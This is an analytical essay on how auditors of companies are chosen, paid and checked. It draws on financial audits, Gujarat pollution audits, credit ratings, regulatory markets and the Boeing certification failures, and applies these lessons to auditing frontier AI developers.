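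Auditors were slow to adopt some basic checks. In the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896, auditors had relied on a manager's false figures for the mill's stock. The English judges excused them, and one called the auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". More than forty years later, McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, was found to have invented about $19m of stock and customer debts. Wiesen reports that many auditors by then inspected stock and wrote to debtors to confirm their debts, but the profession did not require either. American law had required audits of listed companies for several years without establishing whether auditors had to inspect stock.

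### Enron and the inspection of auditors

The Senate's original securities bill of 1933 would have used government auditors. Colonel Arthur Carter, who led New York's accountants, persuaded the committee to rely on private ones. Senator Barkley asked him, "Who audits you?" Carter replied, "Our conscience." Wiesen found little sign that the senators had thought hard about the choice. They were told twice that 85 per cent of companies on the New York exchange already had independent audits, and the chairman wanted to move on after less than eight pages of testimony.

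The new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had authority over audit standards but at first chose not to use it, and the profession largely regulated itself until 2002. Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, shortly after admitting it had overstated several years of profits by nearly $600m in total. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts each year. Enron paid Andersen $52m in 2000, about half of it for work other than the audit.

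Andersen's audit of Enron is a problem for DeAngelo's argument that a large audit firm has little reason to compromise its work for one client. Enron brought in well under one per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of around $9bn, but the Houston partners who handled the account depended on it far more than the firm did. Andersen's staff then shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Its clients left within months. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen did suffer for its lost reputation, as the theory predicts, but only after Enron's shareholders had lost their money.

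Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Firms that audit American public companies must register with the board. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors select audits, read the working papers and question the staff. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies, and it writes audit standards subject to the SEC's approval. Private firms still do the audits, but the board checks their work, which investors cannot do by reading the one-page opinion.

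Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the board. The government would approve its standards, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, argue for compulsory AI audits by professional auditors under government oversight, but note that AI auditing has no universally accepted standards. Such standards may be harder to copy than the board itself. By 2002 accountants had been arguing for a century about what an audit should contain, so the board's inspectors had standards to check audits against.

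### Whether the mandate was worth having

The main economic argument for compulsory audits is that audited accounts are partly a public good. Future shareholders, suppliers and banks can read them for free, and honest accounts make people more willing to trust the stock market. Companies may therefore buy too few audits unless they are required to. Lennox accepts this argument but thinks it does not apply where few outsiders benefit without paying, because shareholders can then decide for themselves whether to have an audit.

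The other argument for compulsory audits is comparability. An investor choosing between two companies needs both to have measured profit in the same way, and a law can oblige companies to conform when they otherwise would not. But requiring audits does not by itself make accounts comparable. Audits had been compulsory in Britain for more than sixty years when Rolls Razor, a maker of washing machines, failed with debts of about £3.2m, although its last accounts had shown net assets of £1.6m. Accounting practices varied so widely that the accountants' own institute set up a committee in 1970 to write common standards. In the United States, too, the stock exchange and the accountants had begun to standardise accounts before the SEC existed.

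Opponents of the mandate say that it forces audits on companies that gain little from them. ProMarket describes an early attempt by George Stigler to test whether federal securities law had helped investors at all. He compared the returns on new shares issued in 1923–28 with those issued in 1949–55 and concluded that the 1933 Act had not improved the quality of new shares. The two periods differed in much besides the law, and critics replied that returns had become less variable. Bourveau and colleagues made a closer comparison between companies that the 1934 Act forced to have audits and companies that already had them. They found no significant difference in how the two groups' market value or liquidity (the ease of trading their shares) changed.

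That comparison would not show a benefit that reached every company equally, such as greater trust in the market. The researchers think such a benefit is unlikely, partly because shares traded outside the regulated exchanges followed similar trends.

Other studies of the 1934 Act are more favourable. Binz and Graham found that reported earnings became more informative to investors after the Act, especially at companies that had previously withheld information and where enforcement was stronger. Zhao, Li and Xu, in *Does Securities Regulation Matter*, found that share price volatility fell more at companies with poor disclosure than at those with good disclosure. These results may be compatible with the finding that compulsory audits had little effect, because the Act also required companies to publish information, and publication may have helped more than auditing.

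Frontier AI developers also need investors, who can ask for audits of any risk to their money. But in the American figures, a fifth of public companies still had no auditor in 1933, after decades of pressure from investors. Those who distrusted these companies could buy other shares, but the bystanders an unaudited AI developer might harm often have no money to withhold from it.

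## Pollution audits in Gujarat and credit ratings: who chooses and pays the auditor

Pollution mostly harms people who neither own the factory nor buy its goods, so a factory gains little from an honest audit of its smoke and waste water. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required yearly pollution audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. By 2009 the plants, the auditors and the state's regulator all thought the results were unreliable, and the regulator let four economists change the arrangement for about half of the plants in a two-year experiment. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors became much more honest and that the plants then polluted less.

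Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, are also paid by those borrowers. The evidence on them is less direct, but some of it comes from a period when borrowers gained a third large agency to choose from.

### Cheap audits under a strict law

The Gujarat scheme was strict on paper. Auditors spent about a day at each plant in each of three seasons, measured its pollution, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's regulator. A plant that failed to file a report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and no audit firm could check the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for false reports.

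A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Plants said they paid about 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said that 10,000 to 15,000 (then $200 to $300) would buy a report. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they recorded.

The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to act on and gave most of them only a cursory look. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the regulator was not following up on them, but it lost the case. Many plants had apparently complied with the mandate by buying an audit like the quick one in the first section's example.

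### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the economists' research network, 233 plants were in the new system and 240 in the old one. The researchers divided the plants at random, so any later difference between the groups was probably due to the audits.

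Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study. The fee covered the sampling and left a modest profit, and it did not depend on what the auditor found.

The researchers also sent staff from independent engineering colleges to check the auditors' work. The staff made unannounced visits to a random fifth of the sites where auditors had taken readings, typically about ten days later, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat visit but not when one would happen. In the first year, nobody told them how a bad result would affect them.

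In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

δ = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

and then averaged the results for air and water. A score of zero meant that the auditor had matched the second team, and a negative score meant that the auditor had understated the pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

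### What the auditors had been reporting

Late in the second year, the engineering colleges also repeated measurements at some plants in the old system and found that the audits there were very inaccurate. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for particles in smoke, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the repeat measurements showed that only 41 per cent did. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

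| Share of smoke readings just under the limit | Auditors | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The auditors' readings clustered just under the legal limit, but the second team's did not cluster in the same way. This makes it hard to believe that the auditors' cluster arose because plants cleaned up only as far as the law requires. The second team also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an auditor could save money by writing down a figure just inside the limit instead of measuring, even when the true figure would have made the client look better.

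Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some false reporting remained, as the second row of the table shows.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year). These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Better auditors signing up for the new system therefore cannot explain the improvement. Higher income cannot explain it either, because it would have given a firm more resources for all of its audits.

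### What the plants did about it

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants in the new system were emitting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the fall as 28 per cent. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the average difference came from a few very dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think those readings were real.

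The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished severely if an audit was accurate. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent. Honest audits did little to reduce pollution at plants that were unlikely to be punished severely.

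Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but both figures depend on several strong assumptions.

### Which changes did the work

The experiment compared the whole package with the old system, so its results don't show how much random assignment, central payment, repeat measurement or pay for accuracy achieved alone. The sample had too few plants to test each separately.

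Paying auditors for accuracy began a year after the other three changes, which provides some weaker evidence of its separate effect. Auditors' readings in the new system had been falling as the plants cleaned up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. The old system showed no such jump. But no plants had the other three changes without the bonuses in the second year, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that repeat visits mattered, since auditors in the old system became more accurate after the second team had visited one of their clients. The data don't isolate the effect of random assignment or of central payment.

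Duflo and colleagues think each part of the reform depended on the others. If auditors had been paid more without any checks, they could have pocketed the extra money or shared it with the plant. With checks but no random assignment, auditors would still have competed for clients and won business through a reputation for leniency. An auditor with a randomly assigned client but a fee of 15,000 rupees could not have afforded to take the samples.

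The design depended on measuring pollution more than once. A second team could take a reading at the same chimney with the same equipment and get a comparable number. Auditors had reason to fear these repeat readings, and the researchers could base bonuses on them. Without them, nobody could have shown that the old reports were false or that the new ones were better.

Gujarat adopted a version of the reform in 2015. Since March of that year, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL does not say whether anybody still repeats a fifth of the measurements. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since put random assignment into national rules, which leave the fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits that a project's owner assigns, so owners may still choose the auditor in some cases. Government inspectors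 keep their role, and an official's report overrides an auditor's if the two conflict. In March 2026 the ministry put the National Productivity Council, a government body, in charge of certifying and registering auditors. After that, the council's website still listed the application forms as coming "soon".

### Why borrowers pay for credit ratings

Ratings run from AAA, for the borrowers most likely to repay, down to D, for those in default. Regulators use ratings to decide how much capital banks and insurers must hold, and some investors are allowed to buy only "investment grade" bonds, meaning BBB or better.

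Investors used to pay for credit ratings, but the agencies could not stop subscribers from passing them on. In the early 1970s the agencies switched to charging the borrower, known as the bond's issuer. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the observation that this switch coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. The issuer now pays, and everyone else reads the rating for free. In 2008 Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged most companies up to 0.0425 per cent of the amount borrowed, or $212,500 on a $500m bond.

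Issuers want high ratings because these make borrowing cheaper. Investors who already own a bond don't want it downgraded, so they have less reason to insist on accuracy than lenders did with company accounts. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a remark that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends".

### Shopping for a rating

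An issuer that can choose among agencies may collect several ratings and publish only the highest. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies independently rate the same bond, and each rating is equally likely to be one grade too high, exactly right or one grade too low. Each agency is right on average, but the highest of the three ratings is too high 19 times in 27 and too low only once, so publishing only that one raises the issuer's rating by two-thirds of a grade on average.

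Issuers benefit from shopping for ratings only when the agencies disagree, and agencies disagree more about complex assets. Becker and Milbourn cite a model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which more complex assets lead to more shopping and more biased ratings. If the agencies want the issuer's next contract, they also have a reason to give generous ratings before any shopping occurs.

Rating agencies can resist pressure from issuers if they are able to rate an issuer that refuses to pay. Moody's and S&P, the two largest, rate essentially every taxable corporate bond sold to the public in the United States, using public accounts if they have to. A company that dislikes their ratings can pay Fitch for a third but cannot suppress the first two. There is much less public information about structured products, which are securities built from pools of other debts, such as mortgages, so an issuer could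 avoid an agency's rating by withholding the details.

The 2008 financial crisis discredited the ratings of structured products, as many highly rated mortgage securities turned out to be far riskier than investors had thought. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, a common kind of structured product. The agency's internal surveillance team had judged these products more accurately than the published ratings, which came from a team closer to the business side. The gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades.

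### A third agency

Legislators and regulators had long hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this on corporate bonds, using Fitch's growth. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than others, so the researchers could test whether Moody's and S&P behaved differently where they faced more competition.

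As Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to the interest investors demanded on the bonds. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one estimate, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

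Figures from company accounts predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew, which suggests that the ratings there had deteriorated, and not that Fitch had simply grown where defaults were hard to foresee. Fitch's share also did not rise particularly in industries where borrowing or profits were growing. Whether competition caused the decline is still open to argument. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examines the question, weighing the pressure to inflate ratings against the agencies' wish to protect their reputations.

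Becker and Milbourn studied only corporate bonds and do not claim to explain the 2008 financial crisis. Fitch already had a substantial presence in structured products early on, so that market had no comparable entry to study. A new competitor also does not always have the same effect. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* looked at ratings of governments between 2000 and 2016 and found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share.

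### When reputation keeps a rater honest

The agencies reply that they would be foolish to sell their good name. Moody's chief executive called reputational capital "more important" in his business, and a Bear Stearns analyst reported in 2007 that S&P put reputation ahead of revenue. A study by Covitz and Harrison, which Becker and Milbourn cite, found strong evidence that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at the two big agencies between 1997 and 2002. Fitch was still building its position for much of that time.

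Becker and Milbourn reconcile that finding with their own by considering the value of a good reputation. An honest agency gives up some revenue now in return for profitable business later. It gains less from honesty if a new rival will take part of that later business. A temporary boom can have a similar effect, because it makes current fees large compared with future ones. Moody's revenue rose from $457m in 1997 to $2,259m in 2007, and Becker and Milbourn think the extra profits in the industry probably came mostly from structured products.

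Reputation also depends on mistakes being noticed. Agencies may rate a bond ten or twenty years before it matures, and few companies default in any given year, so a careless agency can go a long time without being found out. Share analysts, by contrast, make short-term predictions and are paid indirectly by the investors who use their advice, and competition among them seems to have improved their work. In some theories, competition makes reputation matter more, because customers can leave a rater only if they have another to go to. That helps when customers want accuracy, but the issuers who pay for bond ratings generally do not.

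Reputation therefore seems most likely to keep a rater honest when its mistakes come to light quickly, the people who care about those mistakes control its future income, and that income is worth protecting. An AI auditor whom developers choose, and whose worst mistakes would show up only in a rare disaster, meets the first two conditions poorly. It might meet the third if there were only a few auditors.

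### Auditors of AI without a second measurement

Any auditor chosen by the party it audits has the same conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues believe the conflict exists in all third-party audit markets, and in every one they knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. If AI developers pick their auditors, lenient auditors will tend to win work, and having more auditors may only make it easier to find a lenient one. Without bribing anyone, a developer can talk to three firms and hire the one whose proposed tests look easiest to pass.

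Charging up front is only a partial remedy, because the developer still chooses the auditor. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge for their work up front, so that an agency would be paid even if the issuer disliked the rating. Underwriters Laboratories likewise charged for its tests whether the product passed or failed. The auditor then keeps this year's fee whatever it finds, but the client can still hire someone else next year. Random assignment removes that threat, and central payment means the auditor no longer depends on the developer for its fee. Proposals for a pooled fund for AI audits would copy central payment.

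Assigning the client and guaranteeing the fee remove the auditor's reason to flatter the developer, but the auditor can still write a report without looking closely. In Gujarat, the second team's checks addressed this problem. For AI, a second team could repeat some evaluations, such as a test of how many computer networks a model can break into, if the developer gave the team the same version of the model and the same access. The two teams could then compare results much as the engineering colleges did, but they would have to agree on the method first.

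Much of an AI safety audit is harder to repeat than a pollution reading. Staff may answer differently when asked again why managers overruled the safety team, and two competent auditors may disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough. An auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where such learning is costly, as it is with company accounts, but a longer assignment gives the auditor and developer more time to become friendly. The nearest substitute for a second measurement here is probably an inspection of the auditor's working papers, as in American accounting since Enron. The inspector can check what the auditor looked at and whether the conclusions follow, but has no independent measurement to compare them with.

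## Regulatory markets: licensed private regulators for AI

In a regulatory market, a company must hire an auditor but can choose among those the government has licensed, whereas the Gujarat experiment gave factories no choice of auditor. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, set out the general model in a 2017 book. Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, helped her apply it to AI. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), a preprint that first appeared in December 2019, works through the case of commercial drones. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), an article in the law journal *Jurimetrics*, gives the fullest version of the model and applies it to frontier AI models. The idea has reached people drafting laws on independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are government-approved private auditors of AI. Fathom's *Designing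 Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a 2026 workshop on IVOs at which Hadfield gave the keynote.

In a regulatory market, the law would require developers to buy regulatory services from licensed private firms. The proposal is therefore not evidence about whether developers would buy good audits voluntarily. It assumes that they would not buy enough of them, and deals with who should do the work once the law requires it.

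Clark and Hadfield call the licensed firms private regulators because they would have more power than ordinary auditors. A private regulator could write its own rules for the companies that hired it, monitor those companies and collect fines from them. Its authority would come partly from its contracts with the companies and partly from the government.

### Why the government would set only the goals

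Hadfield and Clark think governments face two problems in regulating AI. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that officials cannot turn words like "safe" or "unbiased" into working tests as fast as the technology changes. Governments have therefore tended to leave the details to private standards bodies. This creates the second problem, a democratic deficit, because the engineers who write the standards mostly work for the companies that will use them.

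Letting a private institute write safety standards for steam boilers did little harm in the nineteenth century, because everybody agreed on the goal of preventing riverboat explosions. People disagree about how much bias to tolerate in hiring software, and engineers have no special right to settle the question. The standards bodies haven't solved the technical problem either. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, a business must adopt an AI policy and choose objectives such as fairness, but it decides how to measure them. The public can't easily check these standards. Hadfield and Clark had to pay about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that the same body had issued by 2022, and agree not to share them.

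In a regulatory market, elected governments would decide what outcomes they wanted and private regulators would work out how to achieve them. Guaranteed customers are meant to attract investors and engineers to private regulation. Much of the expertise is inside the AI companies, and Clark and Hadfield imagined OpenAI's safety team leaving to become a private regulator. They also thought companies would share data more readily with a private firm, under a contract, than with a government that might misuse it. That could help outside auditors of AI get the access they often lack.

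### Competing on cost

To get a licence, a regulator would have to show the government that its methods achieve the required outcome. The government would keep checking this, and could suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients failed to achieve it. Companies could switch regulators at any time. They would compare regulators on price and on how little trouble they caused, but not on safety, because every licensed regulator would have to reach the same level of safety.

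Regulatory markets suit self-driving cars especially well. The government would set a maximum accident rate and count the crashes among each regulator's clients. One regulator might demand the cars' driving data and use machine learning to spot dangerous habits, while another might find a cheaper method. If a regulator cut its prices by skimping on the work, its clients would soon have too many crashes and it would lose its licence, so regulators could undercut each other only by finding more efficient methods.

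Regulatory markets work only if the government can measure the outcome. Where it can't, a private regulator can cut its costs by doing less, and competition on price will favour the regulators that do the least. Gujarat's factories bought pollution audits in that sort of market before the experiment.

Switching regulators also has to be easy, and experience with lawyers suggests that it often isn't. Under a 2007 law, a public board in England and Wales approves the bodies that regulate lawyers, and there were nine when Clark and Hadfield wrote. This was formally close to a regulatory market, but the regulators hardly competed, because each was tied to a professional title such as solicitor or barrister, and a lawyer who wanted to change regulator would have had to requalify. The regulators mostly carried on as before. For AI, Clark and Hadfield suggest that a regulator should have to hand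 over its test sets and results when a client leaves.

Private regulators could also work in several countries at once. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States already accept a single private audit of a medical device manufacturer. The governments authorise the auditors and sit in on some of the audits. The number of manufacturers in the scheme rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. The governments still write the standards, often in great detail. The scheme therefore shows that several states can share private auditors, but provides little evidence about whether states can let those auditors choose their methods.

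### Red-teaming for bioweapon risk

Hadfield and Clark illustrate how the scheme would work for frontier AI with an example of red-teaming, which means attacking a model to see whether it can be made to do harm. In their example, the harm is helping someone make a biological weapon.

1. The government announces when it will start licensing red-teaming companies, and a later date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with one of them. The duty covers developers that publish their models for anyone to download as well as those that don't.
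2. It appoints a group of experts to judge applicants against a general principle. A licensed company's work must justify high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks on a model would not make terrorists and other non-state groups better at producing dangerous toxins.
3. The experts decide what counts as "high confidence" and "state-of-the-art". They give early guidance to companies that plan to apply, and then rule on the first applications.
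4. They re-examine the licensed companies, often at first, and raise or refine the requirements as they learn. Over time they may replace some of the general principle with specific measurements.

Non-profit research groups already do some of this testing for developers. Hadfield and Clark expect that the prospect of guaranteed customers would bring such groups larger donations, or lead them to become businesses and raise money from investors.

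The example realistically allows for how little anyone knows at the start. But self-driving cars were such a good case because a government can count crashes, and it can't wait for biological attacks in order to count them. The experts would in practice be judging the regulators' methods, with the outcome as a distant goal. That may well be the best anyone can do, but price competition would then be safe only if the experts could tell a thorough red team from a superficial one, which buyers of audits also find difficult.

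### Too few developers

Hadfield and Clark concede that if only two or three companies develop a given kind of AI, it will be hard to sustain a competitive market in regulating them. Each regulator needs several clients to pay for its research and must be at some risk of losing them to a rival. This is a problem for their own example, because only a handful of companies build frontier models.

A small market also makes regulators less independent. A large accounting firm can survive losing a client, but a private regulator of frontier AI might not. If five frontier developers shared three regulators, two regulators might have two clients each and the third only one, so a developer could take away half or all of a regulator's income by leaving. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could cap each regulator's share of the market, which would prevent a monopoly but divide the same five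 clients among more regulators. Licensing regulators across borders would mean that each country didn't need its own set, but it would not add any frontier developers, since the same few companies sell everywhere.

They also worry about capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they regulate. A private regulator that wants a developer's business might help it cheat on the government's goals. Their main answer is that the government should check results and be willing to revoke licences. They add that rival regulators would have a reason to expose one that cheated, and that a government would find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than 1,000 AI companies. The second point has some force for hiring software or drones. But with five frontier developers, the government would have about as many regulators to watch as companies.

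Regulatory markets therefore seem to suit the many businesses that use AI better than the few that build the most capable models. A red-teaming firm might avoid part of this problem by also working for companies that build products on those models, so that no single developer provided most of its revenue.

### Boeing and the overseer that did not look

Hadfield and Clark say the core risk is that governments will license private regulators and then fail to supervise them. They cite the credit rating agencies before 2008 and Boeing as recent warnings.

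The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees aircraft safety in the United States, but it has long relied on manufacturers' own staff for much of the checking. Clark and Hadfield describe how this changed. Before 2004, the FAA appointed individual engineers at each manufacturer. The company paid them, but they reported directly to the FAA. Under the system that replaced this, the FAA approves a unit inside the company and makes spot checks, while the company chooses and manages the unit's staff.

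Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. In rare conditions, new flight software had behaved in a way that was poorly documented and that the pilots had not been properly trained to handle. According to press reports, Boeing employees had noticed safety problems with the software, but their managers had discouraged them from reporting the problems. Some FAA staff said their managers had pressed them to approve parts of the aircraft quickly.

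Government inspectors had been warning about the system for years. In 2011 they reported 45 cases in which the FAA had missed failures in safety certification, including one with no evidence that anybody had run critical tests on a new engine part. In 2012 they confirmed that FAA managers had overruled staff who wanted to remove the head of Boeing's certification unit. In 2015 they reported that one FAA inspector responsible for nearly 400 company staff had reviewed the work of only nine in the 2014 fiscal year. The FAA's method for deciding how many inspectors it needed left out its dedicated office for Boeing.

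Boeing was certifying its own aircraft, so this was not a regulatory market. Clark and Hadfield think an independent firm would have done better. They imagine a manufacturer's safety staff leaving to form a start-up. The FAA would set the goal that new aircraft be safe and that a typical pilot be able to learn to fly one within a day of study. The start-up would have had reason to test the new software with real pilots, and its employees would not have had Boeing managers telling them to hurry. But there are very few other makers of large airliners, so the start-up would have needed Boeing's business, and Boeing could probably still have put some pressure on it.

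Their other lesson is about money, and under their proposal company fees would cover part of the cost of regulation, which would protect it from budget cuts. But the government would still need its own budget and engineers to check the regulators, both of which the FAA lacked. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* reports on a 2024 workshop where 33 experts discussed how to put regulatory markets into practice. They concluded that governments still needed clearer goals for safe AI and more technical expertise, and that somebody had to build the licensing and insurance systems. The institute sees progress in Canada, where the telephone company TELUS worked with an outside firm, Armilla AI, to test its customer-service tool for accuracy and bias. This is evidence that private firms can supply such tests, but it doesn't show whether a government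 can supervise them.

### Paying auditors who find nothing

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a mathematical model to argue that paying auditors a bounty for every unsafe company they catch would fail. Such bounties seem an obvious way for a government to reward good auditors when it can't tell in advance which ones they are.

In the model, AI companies race to be first with a new capability. A company that neglects safety moves faster but risks a disaster that would cost it the prize. In the paper's main example, unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast and have a 60 per cent chance of disaster. With nobody checking, the paper's formulas give two safe companies 49 units each and two unsafe companies 30 each. But a safe company with an unsafe rival loses the race and gets −1. So a company that expects its rival to neglect safety will do the same, although both would be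 better off if neither did.

A good auditor changes this by catching 60 per cent of unsafe companies and slowing them to half the speed of a safe one. A company with an unsafe rival then gets 39 if it stays safe and at most about 25 if it doesn't, and staying safe is also better against a safe rival. A poor auditor catches nobody, so the payoffs stay the same. Companies can see which kind of auditor they have before they choose, so the ones that do best are safe when the auditor is good and unsafe when it is poor.

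Good auditing costs more than poor auditing. The paper sets a good auditor's profit per company at r_h = −1 and a poor auditor's at r_l = 0, so without help from the government every auditor would choose to audit poorly. Paying all auditors the same fee would not help, because poor auditors would still earn 1 more per company.

A bounty for catching misbehavior doesn't make good auditing profitable either. A good auditor's clients behave because they know it would catch them, so it never collects the bounty, however large it is. A poor auditor doesn't collect it because it fails to notice when its clients misbehave. If every company were reckless to begin with, a large enough bounty would bring in good auditors for a while, but they would lose their income as soon as they had scared the companies into behaving.

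Bova and his co-authors propose paying every auditor an amount g per company, and taking it back if the company turns out to have been unsafe and the auditor missed it. They call this a vigilant incentive. A good auditor's clients behave, so it keeps the money and earns r_h + g. A poor auditor's clients are unsafe, so it keeps the money only if it happens to catch them. Write p_l for its chance of catching an unsafe company. It then earns r_l + g × p_l² on average. (The square presumably comes from the race between two companies, both of which the auditor has to catch.) Good auditing is the better business when r_h + g is larger than r_l + g × p_l², which means

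g > (r_l − r_h) ÷ (1 − p_l²).

With the paper's values, p_l is 0 and the threshold is 1 ÷ 1 = 1. The paper sets g at 1.2, just above the threshold, so the good auditor earns −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 and the poor one earns nothing.

Suppose instead that the poor auditor catches half of the unsafe companies (p_l = 0.5). The threshold rises to 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33. A payment of 1.2 is no longer enough, because the poor auditor keeps it a quarter of the time and so earns 0.3 on average, more than the good auditor's 0.2.

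| What the auditor earns per company | Good auditor | Poor auditor |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | −1 | 0 |
| Bounty of any size, poor auditor catches nobody | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2, taken back after a miss; poor auditor catches nobody | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1.2, taken back after a miss; poor auditor catches half | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1.4, taken back after a miss; poor auditor catches half | 0.4 | 0.35 |

Real AI auditors are more likely to be mediocre than useless, so a government would probably have to pay more than in the paper's main example. It would also get less for its money, since replacing a mediocre auditor with a good one prevents fewer failures than replacing a useless one.

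Combining the two schemes doesn't work well. In the paper's simulations, good auditing survives when a tenth of the payment is a bounty but collapses when a fifth is. Bounties can also arise unintentionally. If auditors won future work by becoming known for exposing unsafe developers, an auditor whose clients all behaved safely would earn no such reputation.

The vigilant payment doesn't keep every auditor good either. If companies get into the habit of being safe whoever audits them, auditors have no unsafe behaviour to miss, so none of them loses the payment. A poor auditor then earns 1.2 while a good one still earns 0.2, so some auditors get lazy. Some companies notice, and unsafe behaviour comes back for a time.

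### What the payment scheme takes for granted

The model assumes a mandate that every company have an auditor. It also matches companies with auditors instead of letting them choose, which makes it closer to Gujarat's random assignment than to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market. This difference matters because a developer that can see which auditors are good, and is free to choose, may well choose a poor one. Bova and his co-authors expect developers to pay more to lenient auditors, but the model includes this only by giving good auditors lower profits.

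Companies must also know how good their auditor is when the government does not. This is plausible, since a developer meets the auditor's staff and sees their tests. If the government could find out too, it could refuse to license poor auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest learning more by checking whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Frequent disagreement would be a bad sign, though agreement would not prove that the auditors were right.

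The standard version of the model has 50 AI companies. When the researchers reduced the number to ten, the payments did less to make companies safe, so the small number of frontier developers is a problem for the payment scheme as well as for a regulatory market. Reducing the number of auditors to ten had no effect, but the model leaves out competition between auditors, and the researchers expect that including it would change this result.

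The model also has a narrow idea of what is good for society. In its basic form it adds up only the companies' own gains and losses. By that measure, safety is worth having when

s × (1 − p_r) < 1,

where s is how many times faster an unsafe company is and p_r is its risk of disaster. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its examples fit this version.) The main example gives 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so companies should be safe. The paper also tries some illustrative figures for large language models, with a risk of 50 per cent and a fourfold gain in speed. These give 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the paper concludes that audits would mostly slow down useful work. A coin-flip chance of disaster looks acceptable here only because nobody outside the companies counts. When the researchers add harm to outsiders equal to about a fifth of the benefit to society of getting the technology early, audits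 look much better and the worry about too much regulation mostly goes away.

Counting the effects on outsiders also weakens the paper's case for private auditors over a government regulator. A public regulator as good at catching unsafe companies as the best private auditors would stop all the unsafe behaviour in cases like the main example, but private auditors would not stop quite all of it. Private auditors still do better in the paper's analysis because they stop investing where audits can't change behaviour, whereas a public regulator keeps punishing companies whose risks are worth taking.

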